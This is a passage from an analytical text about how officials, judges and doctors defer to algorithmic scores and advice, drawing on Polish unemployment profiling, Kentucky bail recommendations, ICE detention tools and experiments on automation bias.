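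Suppose a woman of 52 left school after lower-secondary education, has been out of work for more than two years and lives in a remote village. She gets 1 point for being a woman, 5 for her age, 8 for her education, 6 for the time out of work and 5 for the village:

$$1 + 5 + 8 + 6 + 5 = 25$$

Anyone with more than 22 points left profile I, so she is already out of it before the clerk asks about her attitude. She then explains that she registered for the free health insurance (4) and wouldn't have come if she had other cover (4). She expects the job centre to find her work (7). She hasn't prepared a CV in the past month (4), can't tell when she could start (8), and isn't prepared to do anything to improve her chances (8):

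$$25 + 4 + 4 + 7 + 4 + 8 + 8 = 60$$

Profile III began above 59 points. If the remaining questions add nothing, she falls into it by a single point. This total simply adds up the points for each answer, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe. The ministry's documents also divide the answers into two subtotals, "distance from the labour market" and "readiness" to enter it, and multiply each by a coefficient, so a real total could have been different.

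The profile determined what she could apply for:

- **Profile I**, for people thought to be closest to a job, gave access mainly to job placement. Staff could add training or money to start a business in "justified" cases.
- **Profile II** opened the widest range, including counselling, training, apprenticeships and subsidised jobs. People who refused to cooperate could lose all their entitlements.
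- **Profile III** closed off all the regular programmes. The law allowed outsourced services and two optional programmes instead, but few job centres offered them.

People in profile III kept their health insurance and no longer had to look for work. This was the best result for someone who had registered only for the insurance. Those who wanted a job got very little help, and there was no procedure for appealing against the profile.

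### A formula older than its law

In 2002, the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers could move decisions like these away from front-line officials. They studied the Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. In what they called a street-level bureaucracy, an official decides each case and uses a computer mainly to keep the file. In a screen-level bureaucracy, the official fills in templates and the software steers them towards a result. In a system-level bureaucracy, software processes ordinary cases from start to finish, and staff answer queries and deal with exceptions.

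No official then exercises discretion over a particular student's grant. Someone still has to decide what counts as living away from home, for example, but that decision applies to every student. Bovens and Zouridis argued that this discretion passes to the people who turn the law into software, such as analysts and programmers. These people make general rules much as legislators do, but voters can't remove them and few outsiders see their work.

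They also distinguished laws written as conditions, which a programmer can follow fairly closely, from laws that set a goal and leave officials to weigh the relevant interests. The Polish law set a goal. It required help "appropriate" to a person's needs, and the minister's regulation listed 15 factors, including "readiness to adapt to labour market requirements", without weights. A clerk could have weighed the factors differently for each person, but the software needed one set of points for everybody.

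The Polish job centres were at the screen level, since clerks conducted the interviews and could reject the result. Discretion moved to the designers, as Bovens and Zouridis expected, but ministry officials had more power among them than programmers and statisticians. The officials drew up the questions and points with staff from eight job centres, and the group settled the first set of points by discussion, without statistical analysis. A statistician joined later, but only to improve the questionnaire and adjust the formula to produce a split that the ministry had already chosen. The ministry wanted about 20 per cent of people in profile I, 60 per cent in profile II and 20 per cent in profile III.

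So the designers never chose an outcome to predict. Nobody fitted the points to data on who later found work, or estimated anyone's chances of finding it. Researchers can check the PSA's predictions of missed hearings by counting the hearings people miss, but it is hard to say what would count as a mistake in a score tuned to divide people 20–60–20. The system also missed that target, as Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, gives shares of 2, 65 and 33 per cent.

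The ministry changed the target to 15–70–15 in 2015, after parliament had finished its work on the law. The ministry estimated that the change would affect the classification of more than a tenth of the unemployed, or hundreds of thousands of people.

The team finished the questionnaire and points before Parliament passed the law, which makes it hard to see such software as a translation of the law. The team had a first version in January 2013 and a final one that December. Parliament passed the statute in March 2014, and the minister issued the regulation in May.

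The designers' opinions are easiest to see in the permitted answers. The regulation referred to a person's "reasons" for registering, but the clerk had to enter one main reason. Someone who wanted both a job and health insurance therefore got either 0 points or 4, depending on which the clerk entered. Another question was about what people could do to improve their chances. The options included working without a contract, although Polish labour law required a written one, and commuting for more than an hour and a half each way, which the law didn't require anyone to do. The ministry's handbook treated these answers as signs of openness, and only people who weren't prepared to do anything got 8 points.

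Some of the designers saw the formula as a way around a law they disliked. They believed that many people registered only to get the health insurance. The ministry had already tried to separate the insurance from registration but could not get the finance ministry's approval. Lipsky's housing clerks in Boston also worked around a rule they disliked, but they had to do it one applicant at a time.

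### How rarely clerks changed a profile

The ministry officially gave clerks the final decision, and they could reject a computed profile if they typed in a reason. They did so in 0.58 per cent of cases (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, *Changing social citizenship through information technology*). *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Do algorithms mislead?"; Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021), which also draws on ministry data, reports that staff accepted 99.4 per cent of profiles in the first half-year. About half of the clerks had not changed any profiles, and in almost a third of job centres nobody had changed one.

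The often-repeated figure of about 0.6 per cent is right, but it covers only the system's first six months. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think changes probably became more common in later years. The rate remained below 4 per cent.

Working conditions explain much of this. In 2014 there were 234 unemployed people for every clerk who did this work. The average interview that December lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question the clerk had to fill in. Writing a justification took time. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that an on-screen warning reminded clerks that the system recorded every change. Clerks also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a decision, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Sztandar-Sztanderska's *How Context Matters* (2025) criticises research on oversight for concentrating on people's cognitive limits. In the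 Polish case, she found that policy, organisation, professional factors and the technology itself also affected how well clerks could supervise the algorithm.

Staff may retain more discretion than this low departure rate suggests. In 2019 Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues asked one randomly chosen member of staff at each of 190 job centres what they did when a computed profile seemed wrong to them. Eighteen per cent always changed it, 40 per cent mostly changed it, and 9 per cent changed it about half the time. The remainder mostly left it alone (24 per cent) or always did so (9 per cent).

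A third of these people usually or always let a result stand when they believed it was wrong, which is displacement of discretion on any definition. But well over half said they usually corrected such results, which is hard to reconcile with how few changes the records show. They may have overstated how often they did so, or they may seldom have disagreed with the computer. They may also have dealt with the problem earlier, while entering the answers.

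### Discretion in data entry

The ministry advised clerks not to show people the list of permitted answers, so an unemployed person heard an open question and the clerk decided which option matched the reply. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe clerks rewording questions that people found confusing. Clerks could also skip a question if they thought they already knew the answer.

When a clerk asked what made it hard to find work, she had to choose from 22 answers, which didn't include homelessness or a criminal record. One clerk said that if she thought a homeless person's problem was the lack of an address, she ticked "too much competition", and if it was personal hygiene, she ticked a lack of job-search skills. Another strategy was to look for a difficulty that was on the list, such as poor health. A third was to make sure that a homeless person ended up in profile III whatever the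 computed total.

Conditional answers caused a similar problem. People said they would move abroad or commute for three hours a day, but only if the pay was good enough, and the clerk had to decide quickly whether that counted as readiness. Suppose the woman with 60 points had said she might consider a longer journey for decent money. If the clerk ticks a willingness to commute, the woman drops below the boundary and can apply for training. If the clerk takes her answer as an excuse and ticks "not prepared to do anything", she gets the full 60 points and can't apply. Either way, the records show that the clerk accepted the computer's result.

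Some clerks used this freedom to get the result they wanted, much as American judges had done with the sentencing guidelines. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, found that staff were critical of the algorithm and reluctant to override it, but also worked around it without openly correcting it. Niklas reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to match what the unemployed person expected, while many others treated the computer's result as final. The Polish research does not establish how often clerks worked around the algorithm.

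This makes the adherence rate even less informative than usual. In Dane County, the judge did not fill in the PSA, so the recommendation at least did not come from her own entries. A Polish clerk who accepted 99.4 per cent of profiles was agreeing with a calculation based largely on what she had entered herself. Her agreement could mean that the score changed her mind or that she had influenced it through her entries. To tell which, a researcher would need recordings of the interviews to compare what people told the clerk with what she ticked.

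Not all of this is professional judgment. A clerk who has 20 seconds for a question and guesses the answer is adding noise. Even when she uses her experience well, nobody can check her judgment. If she openly changes a profile, she has to write down a reason, which a supervisor can read and dispute. But if she ticks "too much competition" for a homeless man, she leaves a false record that he can't correct because he never sees it. A ministry that studied the answers would learn nothing about homelessness from his.

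### Why the system ended

The ministry refused to publish the questions and points, saying that people would give false answers to get a better profile. A Polish online magazine published leaked documents in 2014. The Panoptykon Foundation, a digital rights group, then asked the ministry for the algorithm and went to court when it refused. In April 2016 an administrative court ruled that the algorithm was public information.

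AlgorithmWatch reports that a review by Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the country's profiling system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, partly because disabled people, single mothers and rural residents were more likely to end up in profile III. In the government's evaluation, 44 per cent of job centres considered profiling useless in their daily work, and 80 per cent wanted it changed.

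Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred the case to the Constitutional Tribunal, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have specified in the statute which personal data the job centres could use, instead of leaving this to a minister's regulation. This formal objection was decisive, and the government abolished profiling in 2019. In principle, parliament could have met the objection by moving the minister's list into the statute, and the job centres could have kept using the same questionnaire.

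## How a score becomes a recommendation

Polish job centres gave clerks a profile of each person that determined what help that person could get. With most risk scores, someone still has to choose the cut-off that turns a score into advice. The effect of that choice is unusually clear in Kentucky, because judges there had scores for years before the state added recommendations.

### Who chose fourteen?

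From March 2011 to June 2013, pretrial officers in Kentucky, who work for the courts, scored defendants on 12 yes-or-no questions worth up to 24 points in total. A score of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. The officer phoned a judge, without the defendant on the call, and reported the risk level but not the points. The judge then decided on bail in a few minutes.

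On 8 June 2011 a new law, House Bill 463, added a recommendation that judges release low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, which people have to pay to get out of jail. The law recommended nothing for high-risk defendants. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in 2018 who could not pay $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

If the young shoplifter from the Public Safety Assessment example had no steady means of support, he would have scored 12 points in Kentucky: 7 for the pending case, 2 for the missed hearing, 2 for the earlier misdemeanour and 1 for the lack of support. The officer then had to verify that he had lived in the area for a year by reaching five people through his mobile phone who could confirm it. If all five did, his score stayed at 12 and the state recommended release without money bail. If only four did, his score rose to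 14, and the judge heard that he was "high risk" and received no recommendation.

The choice of 14 as the cut-off determined how many people the recommendation covered. About 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, whereas judges had been releasing only 32 per cent without money bail. Albright calculates that a state using the same predictions but wanting to match its judges' existing practice would have recommended release only for scores below 4. A cut-off of 2 would have pushed judges to be stricter.

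Risk predictions rank people, and a ranking is enough when the number of places is fixed. A county with a set number of homes for homeless people, for example, can offer those homes to the most vulnerable first. Bail has no fixed number of places, so the state also has to choose a cut-off, which determines how many releases the tool recommends. Better predictions can't show which cut-off is right, and a tool's AUC, which measures how well it ranks people, is the same whichever one the state picks.

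### Before and after June 2011

The formula stayed the same in June 2011, so it can't explain a sudden change in decisions that month. Albright used about 131,000 first bail decisions to estimate the recommendation's added effect on them.

One of her designs, differences-in-differences, compares two groups over time. Low- and moderate-risk defendants got a recommendation in June 2011 and high-risk defendants didn't. Anything else that made judges more lenient that summer should have affected both groups, so subtracting the high-risk group's change from the other group's removes it. By this method, lenient decisions (those without money bail) rose by about 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, from 31 per cent, an increase of about half. Judges still set money bail or ordered detention for more than half of the people the state wanted released without money bail.

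Her other design looks only at people near the cut-off, since a defendant with 13 points is almost as risky as one with 14. After the law, those just below the cut-off were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get a lenient decision. Not all of this gap comes from the recommendation. The judge also heard "moderate" instead of "high", and defendants just above the cut-off more often had an earlier felony conviction. But both differences existed before the law too, when the gap was 6.5 points. If $R$ is the effect of the recommendation, $L$ the effect of the label and $F$ the effect of the felony convictions, then

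$$\underbrace{12.7}_{R+L+F}-\underbrace{6.5}_{L+F}=\underbrace{6.2}_{R}$$

Only 16 per cent of defendants with 14 points got a lenient decision, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40 per cent.

This subtraction works only if judges heard the labels as often before the law as after it. The law made the risk level a compulsory part of the phone call, and before that an officer could leave it out. To estimate how often this happened, Albright turned to the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it. If a label matters only when the judge hears it, judges had been hearing it in about $7.9/9.9 \approx 80$ per cent of cases. The remaining 20 per cent contaminates the estimate:

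$$R = 6.2 - 0.2L$$

The label effect $L$ can be at most $6.5/0.8 \approx 8.1$ points, so $R$ lies between 4.6 and 6.2. This gives Albright's main result, that recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for marginal cases. Albright put the increase at 50 per cent in a March 2024 version of the paper.

The range is calculated as if the 80 per cent were exact, and it is sensitive to that figure. If judges had heard the label in only half of the earlier cases, $L$ could be as high as 13. Since $6.2 - 0.5 \times 13$ is slightly below zero, the recommendation might then have had no effect at the cut-off. The estimates from before the law are also noisy, because they cover less than three months.

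Albright has a simpler check that does not need the 80 per cent figure. She looked at people arrested for a misdemeanour who had no points, meaning no missed hearings, pending case or convictions. Any judge could tell from the phone call that these people were low risk, so the label "low risk" added almost no information. Before the law, judges released 66 per cent of them without money bail, and the recommendation raised this by 14 to 15 percentage points. It is hard to see how a better prediction could explain that increase.

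The table compares her differences-in-differences estimates for three groups. The last column shows the share of disagreements that disappeared, calculated with the formula from the opening section.

| Defendants | Lenient before | Rise (points) | Rise relative to before | Disagreements removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All low and moderate risk | 31% | 15 | 48% | 22% |
| Score of 13 | 18% | 10.1 | 56% | 12% |
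| Misdemeanour, no points | 66% | 14.6 | 22% | 43% |

Albright reports effects relative to the earlier rate, which makes the recommendation's effect appear largest for people near the cut-off. Measured by disagreements removed between judges and the recommendation, the effect was largest for people who were obviously low risk. Judges had been setting money bail or ordering detention for a third of those people, and these decisions fell by more than 40% once the state recommended against them.

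### What else the law changed

The recommendation was a small part of House Bill 463, which ran to about 150 pages. The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which would have changed the mix of people in jail, so Albright left those offences out of the analysis.

Other parts of the package are harder to separate from the score. A judge who went against the recommendation had to give a reason, although a couple of words such as "flight risk" were enough. The recommendation also came from the legislature. Judges might have reacted in much the same way to a statute that recommended release for anyone without a pending case, without mentioning a score. The study therefore shows the effect of official advice based on a score, but not how much of that effect depended on the score.

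The effect may not have lasted either. Figures from Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar who studied the same reform earlier, show that release without money bail rose by 13 percentage points in the months after the law, but more than half of the gain had disappeared by early 2016 (The Intercept, 2020). Kentucky switched to the Public Safety Assessment in July 2013, so some of this decline happened under a different tool.

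### Belief or blame

Albright sets out two theories of why a recommendation might matter. The recommendation may change what the judge believes about the defendant, for instance if she infers from it that his risk is low. Automation bias would also work this way. Or it may change what happens to the judge if she turns out to be wrong.

The second theory starts from the fact that everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who is then arrested for a robbery, but no one ever finds out when she jails someone who would have come back to court and harmed nobody. Albright's model assumes that judges care only about the damage to their reputation, which simplifies the algebra but is too cynical as a description of judges.

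In a simplified version, let $p$ be the judge's estimate of the chance that the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Let $c$ be the cost to her if that happens after a lenient decision, and $d$ the expected cost to her of setting money bail. She avoids money bail when

$$p \times c < d$$

Suppose $c = 10$ and $d = 3$. She then releases defendants without money bail if $p$ is below 0.30. She requires money bail from a defendant whose risk she puts at 0.40, since $0.40 \times 10 = 4$, which is more than 3.

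Now suppose the state recommends releasing him. If he disappears, she can point out that she followed the legislature's advice, and the legislature takes part of the blame. Say this lowers $c$ to 6. The limit rises to $3/6 = 0.50$. She still thinks his risk is 0.40, but she now releases him because $0.40 \times 6 = 2.4$, which is less than 3.

The reverse should happen when the advice is to detain. If ignoring it would raise $c$ to 15, the limit falls to 0.20, and she sets money bail for people she would otherwise have released. Albright cites a Milwaukee district attorney who faced calls for his removal after a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime. Critics complained in part that the bail did not fit the risk assessment. Albright also cites New York judges who often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to.

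The theories predict different results in Kentucky. If recommendations only change beliefs, adding one to a risk level that judges already know should not affect their decisions. If recommendations change the consequences judges face for their decisions, lenient decisions should become more common below the cut-off and stay as common above it, which is roughly what happened.

So the belief theory on its own probably doesn't explain what happened in Kentucky, but the blame theory isn't the only alternative. Having to give a reason makes setting money bail slightly more work, and if that had raised $d$ from 3 to 5, the limit would also have moved to 0.50 with $c$ still at 10. Judges may also have decided that the legislature had the right to set how much risk Kentucky should accept. Either explanation would produce the same pattern in the data as a reduction in blame. Albright says only that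 her results are "consistent with" lower liability, and she now words the abstract more broadly, in terms of "the cost of certain decisions".

Some other evidence does suggest that judges follow recommendations to avoid blame. According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing re-election are much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and return to normal shortly afterwards. An approaching election changes how much a mistake could hurt the judge, but gives her no new information about the defendant. However, the same pattern would also appear if judges got tougher on dangerous-looking defendants before any election, with or without software.

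In the 2024 version of the Kentucky paper, Albright also found that Black defendants gained less from the recommendation than white defendants with identical scores, mainly because judges in areas with more Black defendants responded to it less. She suggested that the recommendation gave those judges less political cover, but other explanations, including prejudice, are possible. The 2025 version omits this analysis.

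### Taking release off the list

A designer can also change the advice by removing a possible recommendation. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses a risk tool to help officers decide whether to detain people during immigration proceedings. The tool could recommend detention, release or referral to a supervisor until June 2017, when ICE removed the release option. A data analysis in a court declaration published by the NYCLU (2020), a New York civil liberties group, indicates that the tool could no longer recommend bond from about February 2015.

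*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) compares decisions made just before and after 5 June 2017. Releases, including those on bond, fell from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent. A gradual hardening of policy under the new administration would not by itself explain a sudden drop on that date. The tool now recommended detention in more than 90 per cent of cases, but officers went against detention recommendations only slightly more often than before. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release.

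The drop looks like the reverse of what happened in Kentucky, but it is harder to interpret because, as Hausman explains, ICE also changed the flight-risk scores and cut referrals to supervisors by two thirds at the same time. Officers may have detained more people because the new scores made them look riskier ($p$), because nothing on the screen now supported a release ($c$), or because supervisors reviewed fewer cases. Hausman can't separate the effect of the scores from that of the recommendations.

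Unlike judges, ICE officers also answer to supervisors. When the software stopped recommending release, officers could reasonably have read the change as an instruction. Even before the change, they rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations and almost never rejected a recommendation to detain. The asymmetry of blame could explain this pattern, but so could officers knowing what management wanted.

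Hausman describes the episode as a policy change that ICE carried out through its software. Kentucky's legislature made a similar change in the lenient direction, but in a published statute, where anyone who objected to the cut-off could see it.

### The same assessment, a different decision

The critics' argument about objectified data is mostly that officials defer to a score because their institution treats it as the better source of knowledge about the person. The Kentucky results suggest that advice can change decisions even when officials don't defer for this reason. Judges made different decisions about people with no record and a minor charge, though they had no reason to change their view of how risky those people were.

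Whether this displaces the judge's discretion depends on why she used her old threshold. In the invented example, her assessment of the man still matters, because she would set money bail if she put his risk at 0.60. The state has changed the threshold she compares that assessment with. If the old threshold reflected her own view of acceptable risk, her judgment has lost some influence. But if she privately thought 0.50 was the right limit and stopped at 0.30 because she feared bad press, the recommendation lets her act on her own view, and her adherence rate rises because her judgment has more influence.

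Advice to detain can instead reduce a judge's influence over the decision, even if she never doubts her own assessment. She may believe that a defendant should go home but jail him because she could not defend releasing someone labeled "high risk".

The Kentucky evidence can't show how often advice overrides what a judge noticed in person, because the judges there never met the defendants and had little information that only they knew. Albright listened to eight sample calls from 2019, in which the judge heard the defendant's name and age, the risk information, the charges and a description of the incident from the police report.

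If blame explains much of the effect, teaching judges to be sceptical of predictions would do little to protect their judgment. They could distrust the score completely and still follow the recommendation, because they would have to answer for ignoring it.

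## How people weigh an algorithm's advice

Bail records don't show whether Kentucky's judges believed the scores. Psychologists can measure people's beliefs more directly in experiments, where participants, unlike judges, don't risk blame if a released defendant commits a robbery. The psychologists ask each participant for an estimate before and after she sees the advice.

### How far people move

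Researchers often summarise the result as the weight of advice (WOA), which is how far she moves towards the advice as a share of how far she could have moved:

$$\text{WOA} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Suppose a bail officer puts a man's chance of missing court at 30 per cent. The tool puts it at 50 per cent, and she settles on 36. Her weight of advice is

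$$\frac{36 - 30}{50 - 30} = 0.3$$

She would have scored 0 by ignoring the tool and 1 by copying it.

The weight of advice can be misleading when a person's first estimate is close to the advice. If the advice is 50 and she moves from 48 to 52, the ratio is 2, although she has hardly changed her mind. If she starts at 50, it is undefined. Researchers often cut off values below 0 and above 1, which also hides anyone who moved away from the advice.

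The weight of advice measures how far people move their estimates toward the advice, not whether their decisions change. If an algorithm's advice moves an officer's estimate of a man's risk from 30 to 36 per cent, and she asks for money bail only above 40 per cent, her decision stays the same. If her limit is 35 per cent, she will now ask for bail, and he may go to jail. Even a small weight can therefore change many decisions when many cases lie near the limit.

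Nor does a large weight mean poor judgment. If her errors and the tool's are unrelated, and neither is too high or too low on average, the most accurate mixture gives the tool a weight of

$$w = \frac{\sigma_H^2}{\sigma_H^2 + \sigma_M^2}$$

Here $\sigma_H$ is the typical size of her errors and $\sigma_M$ is the typical size of the tool's. If hers is 20 points and the tool's is 10, the best weight to give the tool's advice is $400/500 = 0.8$. Useful private information makes her errors smaller, so she should give the tool less weight when she has it. In practice, she is unlikely to know either $\sigma_H$ or $\sigma_M$.

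### Aversion, appreciation and bias

Experiments on whether people trust algorithms seem to contradict each other. In *Algorithm aversion*, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) asked participants to forecast outcomes such as how well business school applicants would later do. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how they turned out. Everyone then chose whether to bet on the model or a person. People who had seen the model make mistakes were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person.

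Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) that people gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. Participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, before they saw the advice. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which reduced their accuracy.

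Studies of automation bias usually include advice that the researchers know to be wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced radiologists and from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced ones.

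These findings conflict less than their names suggest, because each uses a different comparison, and one small change of mind can fit all three. Suppose the officer who moved from 30 to 36 would have moved only to 34 if a colleague had told her 50. She gives the computer a weight of 0.3 and the colleague 0.2, which is algorithm appreciation. If the tool's advice should get a weight of 0.8, she is also far too reluctant to use it. And if the tool was wrong about this man and his file showed why, her move towards its advice was automation bias.

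Another difference that matters is what people in the experiments saw of the algorithm's performance. Dietvorst and his colleagues showed people the model's mistakes, Logg and her colleagues did not, and the radiologists first saw the software get ten cases right. Outside the laboratory, judges see mistaken releases but not needless detentions. If seeing errors puts people off algorithms, judges should lose faith faster in advice to release than in advice to detain.

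People also defer more when disagreeing takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, and people with a better opinion of AI also corrected fewer. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when advice is hard to check. The Polish clerks had minutes for each interview and had to type a reason for any change, which should produce a lot of deference.

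### Advice that fits a stereotype

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports that people in the Netherlands did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than a human expert's in any of three experiments, one of which used 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction along with other information that should have made them doubt it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. The experiments came close to directly testing the claim, made by critics of objectified data, that a computed result has an authority that a person's experience lacks.

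This is fairly good evidence against the claim about authority, but it doesn't cover the pressure that a supervisor or a recorded override can add. The civil servants also took part shortly after a national scandal over an algorithm used to check childcare benefits, so they may have been unusually wary.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for "selective adherence", the tendency to follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype about the person's group. They found it in a sample of ordinary citizens, whether the advice came from an algorithm or an expert, but not among the civil servants. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. That may be right, but the evidence for selective adherence so far comes from citizens playing the part of officials. If officials did behave this way, an overall adherence rate could easily fail to show it, because they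 would follow the advice too often for one group and too seldom for another.

### When a score makes risk matter more

In an experiment with judges that Geddes reports, risk information turned poverty into an aggravating factor. This may be because the judges raised their estimates of how risky poor defendants were, or because they kept the same estimates but cared more about risk.

*Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2021) reports an experiment testing whether a risk score only improves people's predictions or also changes how they weigh risk in their decisions. The participants, 2,140 lay people in the United States, played officials deciding on pretrial release or on government loans for home improvements. The key comparison was between people who perceived the same risk in a case, some with a score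 and some without. If a score only improves predictions, the two groups should make the same decisions.

The risk scores made people's predictions more accurate, but they also changed how people used those predictions in their decisions, which counteracted the benefit. In the loan setting, people who had the score were more cautious at every level of perceived risk, and this reduced government aid by 8.3 per cent. In the pretrial setting, an increase in perceived risk affected the decisions of people who had the score more strongly, and this raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9 per cent.

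In Kentucky, the legislature changed judges' thresholds by recommending release. Green and Chen's results suggest that a prediction alone can also change them, even when nobody has proposed a new threshold. A court that buys a risk tool only to inform its judges may end up with a different bail policy. However, the effects were small, and the participants were lay people deciding imaginary cases, with no professional habits to rely on. Green and Chen say that their results do not reflect the behaviour of experts making real decisions.

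People who can correct an algorithm's advice may not do so where it is least accurate. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova (2024) let some participants adjust an algorithm's recommendations in a prediction task. People were more willing to use the algorithm when they could adjust it, but they were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. This was also an online experiment, and professionals may know more about where a tool goes wrong. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people depart from a tool's advice mainly when it is most wrong.

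### Two scores for the same applicant

In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) studied professionals making real decisions at a highly selective US university. In the 2022 admissions round, applicants no longer had to submit standardised test scores, and applications had risen. The university introduced a computed score to help staff decide which applications to read early and avoid overlooking strong candidates.

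The researchers built two models of about equal quality, because it would have been unethical to give real applicants scores known to be worse. One model was trained on the previous year's applicants and the other on the previous two years'. Tested on 2020–21 applicants who were not in the training data, the models had AUCs of 0.869 and 0.878. Each model sorted applicants into ten equal bands, numbered 1 to 10, by their predicted chance of admission.

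The two models were about equally accurate overall, but they put 73 per cent of applicants in different bands. For each of the 19,545 applications, the researchers randomly chose which model's score to show the staff, who did not know which model it came from. If staff relied on the score, applicants whose higher score was shown should have been admitted more often than those whose lower score was shown.

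For the 14,305 applicants whose two scores differed, showing staff the higher one raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the true effect could easily be zero. The effect didn't grow steadily with the gap between the scores. In one group with a gap of three bands, applicants did noticeably worse when staff saw the higher score, probably by chance.

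Lee and colleagues say that their data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point. Only about 4 per cent of these applicants were successful when staff saw the lower score, so one extra point would increase their chances by a quarter. Albright estimated that Kentucky's recommendations raised lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent for marginal cases, a relative effect that the admissions experiment only narrowly rules out. The test was also fairly mild, since 45 per cent of the disagreements were by a single band.

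Applicants with higher displayed scores were admitted more often. The same pattern would appear if nobody had looked at the scores, because the models had learned to predict the university's own decisions. The pattern is therefore not enough to support Lee and colleagues' conclusion that the scores influenced admissions decisions.

The researchers acknowledge two possible explanations for the result. Staff may have given the score little weight, or they may have given it a lot of weight but treated a 6 and a 7 as much the same. Under the second explanation, a score of 1 could still have led staff to reject an application. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because every applicant had a score, and the two scores were usually close.

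The setting also made it easy for staff to disagree with the score. The university presented it as a rough guide to what to read first, attached no recommendation or cut-off to it, and expected staff to weigh essays and circumstances. Staff also had recommendation letters that the models did not have. If people follow advice partly to protect themselves from blame, we would expect less deference here, because staff who disagreed with the score were not rejecting a recommendation. Lee and colleagues did not vary these features, so they can't say which of them mattered.

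### Doctors given wrong answers

In several recent experiments, doctors received advice from large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This advice is a written answer with reasons, so doctors can't weigh it in quite the same way as a number.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had taken a 20-hour course on using large language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

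Doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9 per cent on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice was wrong in only half of the cases, so the loss on those cases was probably about twice as large.

The paper attributes this loss to automation bias, but the trial can't establish that because it had no group without ChatGPT. A doctor who spotted every planted error, ignored the advice and worked the case out alone would still tend to score lower than one who had been given the right answer. The 14-point loss therefore combines the harm of being misled with the loss of useful help, and we don't know how much each contributed.

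Asking doctors for an answer before they see the advice solves this problem. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 doctors in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors then saw a language model's answer with links to its sources, said whether the sources supported it, and answered again. The model's errors were real ones, not planted for the study. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent, as doctors corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones.

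In 171 cases the doctor was wrong at first and the model was right, and doctors switched to the right answer in 64 per cent of them. In another 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong, and doctors kept their correct answer in 65 per cent of them but gave it up in the rest. Doctors therefore took the model's advice into account but did not always follow it.

Rates of automation bias are hard to compare without checking their denominators. The dermatologists' 17 harmful switches are 35 per cent of the 48 cases in which the advice could mislead, but only 2 per cent of all 736 decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathology experts, reports a rate of about 7 per cent, because the experts dropped a correct estimate for wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments. This is a share of all assessments, so the comparable figure for the dermatologists is 2 per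 cent, about a third of the pathology experts' rate, rather than 35 per cent.

The dermatologists kept their own correct answer in 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported a wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 when they thought none did. Chanda and colleagues see a safety risk in citations that appear to support an error. However, the numbers are small, and the doctors judged the sources after reading the answer. Doctors already persuaded by the answer may have been more likely to think the sources supported it, in which case the citations had less influence than it seems.

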